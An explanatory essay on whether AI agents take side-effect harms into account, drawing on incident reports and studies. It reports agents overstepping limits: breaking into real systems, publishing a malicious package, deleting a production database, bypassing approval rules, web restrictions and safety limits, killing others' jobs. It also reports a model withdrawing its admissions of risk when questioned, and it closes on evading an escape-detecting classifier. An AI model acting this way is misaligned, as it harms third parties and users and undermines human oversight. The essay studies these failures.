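Suppose an agent has to finish a computation by morning on a shared machine. The machine is full, but the agent could make room by killing a colleague's job, destroying eight hours of the colleague's work. In one version of the experiment, the colleague is awake and can shut down the agent's computation in return. In the other, the colleague is asleep and won't notice until after the deadline.

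| Kind of agent | Colleague awake | Colleague asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the harm, or ignores it | Kills the job | Kills the job |
| Allows for the harm only because of the reaction | Leaves it alone | Kills the job |
| Cares about the harm itself, or obeys a rule against it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

If the agent kills the job in both versions, the experimenter could learn whether it foresaw the harm by asking it, before it acts, what killing the job would do. If the agent leaves the job alone in both, it may be overcautious, which the experimenter could test by adding a version in which nobody needs the job any more.

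Agents built on language models don't do the same thing every time, so an experimenter has to compare rates. The experimenter would need about 290 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 30% rate from a 20% rate.

None of the studies and incident reports described below makes this comparison. Most record what agents did in a single situation. Such a record can sometimes show whether an agent foresaw a harm, but it rarely shows why an agent avoided one.

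### Evidence that the harm is real

The closest test of whether an AI system considers side effects because its plan needs to succeed is Anthropic's September 2026 investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Its experiments varied how clear it was that the harm was real, but not whether the people harmed could respond.

The models were doing hacking exercises, each with a fictional target and a secret to retrieve. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, so that a fictional employee would install it. Instead, 15 outside computers installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of these computers leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into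 a real company's database.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 many times from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with and without edits to what it had just seen. Without edits, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs. Edits that added signs of a real website raised this to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way, so it often went ahead despite foreseeing possible harm. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing despite admitting some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

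The model did change its behaviour after reading a line that unambiguously identified the site as a live host on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The line contained nothing about whether anyone could stop the model, so the model may have given up the upload because of the harm itself. But a planner that chose actions only by their chance of success might also have given up, because a fictional employee is unlikely to download software from a real website. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to make the real site just as useful for the exercise.

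Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, though these clues did not affect the company's ability to fight it off.

Most of the victims had no chance to influence the task. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in the three incidents known by July had detected the break-ins before Anthropic told them. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time. If a victim's reaction only means that an agent has to try again, the agent has little reason to change its plan.

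### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company judged their impact to be minimal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Soares expected similar behaviour from systems that finish long tasks.

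Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used it to run its own commands there and finish its calculations. Mythos 5, working for an Anthropic researcher, found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and used one to query a database without paying. Several models also used free link-shortening services to get around length limits that Anthropic had put on some of its web tools for safety.

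A fee or a technical limit is a reaction that people prepare in advance. The agents took these barriers into account by changing their plans, but the new plans didn't protect the interests behind the barriers. The published details don't show whether the agents considered the agency's lost fee.

Other cases look more like harms the model didn't foresee. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

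On 18 July 2026, the same model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It used the page's form to report seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that the model's instructions ruled out entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it may revise this view after further analysis. If Anthropic is right, the model probably didn't foresee that it might mislead a murder investigation.

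The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, but their reaction came long after the task was over and couldn't affect it.

### Failures that users notice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. With the help of a language model, they identified 4,367 posts (2.7%) in which an agent had handled a job in a way its user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 failures in 23 categories, including exceeding the agent's authority, misreporting what it had done and using up resources without making progress. The counts don't measure how often agents fail, because people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences and the language model missed about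 a third of the failures when checked against human readers.

Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate such failures. The failures they considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. This is a problem for the argument from reactions, because the user is usually best placed to stop an agent. A serious harm that the user misses may hinder an agent less than a minor one that the user sees at once. The posts describe what users experienced, so they can't show whether an agent overlooked a harm or ignored it.

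People's ability to respond also depends on how they set up the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred whether a person took part in every step or the agent took the lead, but people could see, stop and undo less when the agent worked alone.

During a freeze on changes in July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, which holds the data a live service depends on. The agent then admitted that it had acted without permission, but the founder learned of the deletion only after it was done. In another incident that year, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland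 China offline for about thirteen hours, which affected customers who had never dealt with the agent.

The Replit agent broke an explicit instruction, but its confession doesn't show that it foresaw the loss. Kiro got around the approval rule, but that doesn't show that it expected an outage. Both harms probably also spoiled the agents' own work, since a software task has gone badly if it leaves a database missing or a service down. The argument implies nothing about how agents this unreliable will behave. The incident databases also record only failures, so they can't show how often an agent foresaw a harm and chose a safer route.

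### Harms that fall between agents

A team of agents can overlook a harm that a single agent would deal with. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

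The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The gap between teams and single agents didn't consistently grow or shrink with more capable models.

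Teams did worse on the sepsis task partly because they tested the finished program less often than single agents did and noticed fewer harms. They were also less likely to fix the harms they noticed, and more likely to treat them as another agent's responsibility. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the program and noticed harm reduced the difference to 17 points, and adjusting for whether anyone tried to fix the harm reduced it to 4. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

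Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the team's sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32. Catching sepsis was one of the two stated goals, so the missed patients weren't a side effect. An agent can fail to account for a harm that its goal mentions if it thinks another agent is handling it.

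*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. In 25 of its 77 scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each gave their own agent a list of jobs to run overnight, on a shared budget too small for all the jobs. The agents could kill one another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without agreement or warning 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

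An agent that kills a job almost certainly foresees that the job won't finish, so the agents seem to have foreseen and accepted these harms. Runs with such takeovers usually produced more valuable work in total than runs of the same scenario without them, so retaliation, if any, didn't cancel out the gains. Opus 5 may have held back because it was concerned for the other users, had a rule against interfering, or expected trouble.

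An experimenter could make the missing comparison in this set-up by varying whether the owner of a killed job can restart it in time. Paliskara and colleagues instead varied whether agents could message one another. Opus 5's teams achieved 30% of the best possible value with messages and 7% without. But messages let agents coordinate as well as complain, and the researchers reported takeovers only for teams that could send messages.

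Some agents in their clinic scenarios took one harm into account and neglected another. The calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient in time meant moving a routine patient to another slot and telling them. When Opus 5's teams failed an urgent patient, they usually offered a later day and left the routine booking alone. They did this for 75% of the urgent patients they failed when each patient's information came in one call, and for 57% when it came in several. This spared the routine patients, but it also saved the agents work, so concern for those patients may not have been the reason. With firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to follow through, the share of cases in which both patients got a suitable appointment rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

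### Whether newer models take more care

Some tests show large improvements. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises part of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed one test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the earlier Opus 4.5. When testers wrote the beginning of its response in a coding session, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.6 had, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

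Yet Mythos Preview also ran commands on the university's server, and the later Mythos 5 did worse in some respects. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

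Newer, more capable models may have a lower rate because of how developers trained them, even if they are no better at predicting harm. In a separate test, Anthropic found that more alignment training made a model less likely to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

Developers can also make the reaction to a side effect come soon enough to affect the agent's task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent that knew about the classifier and cared only about finishing its task would have a reason to stay inside the environment, but also a reason to look for a way out that the classifier doesn't recognise.
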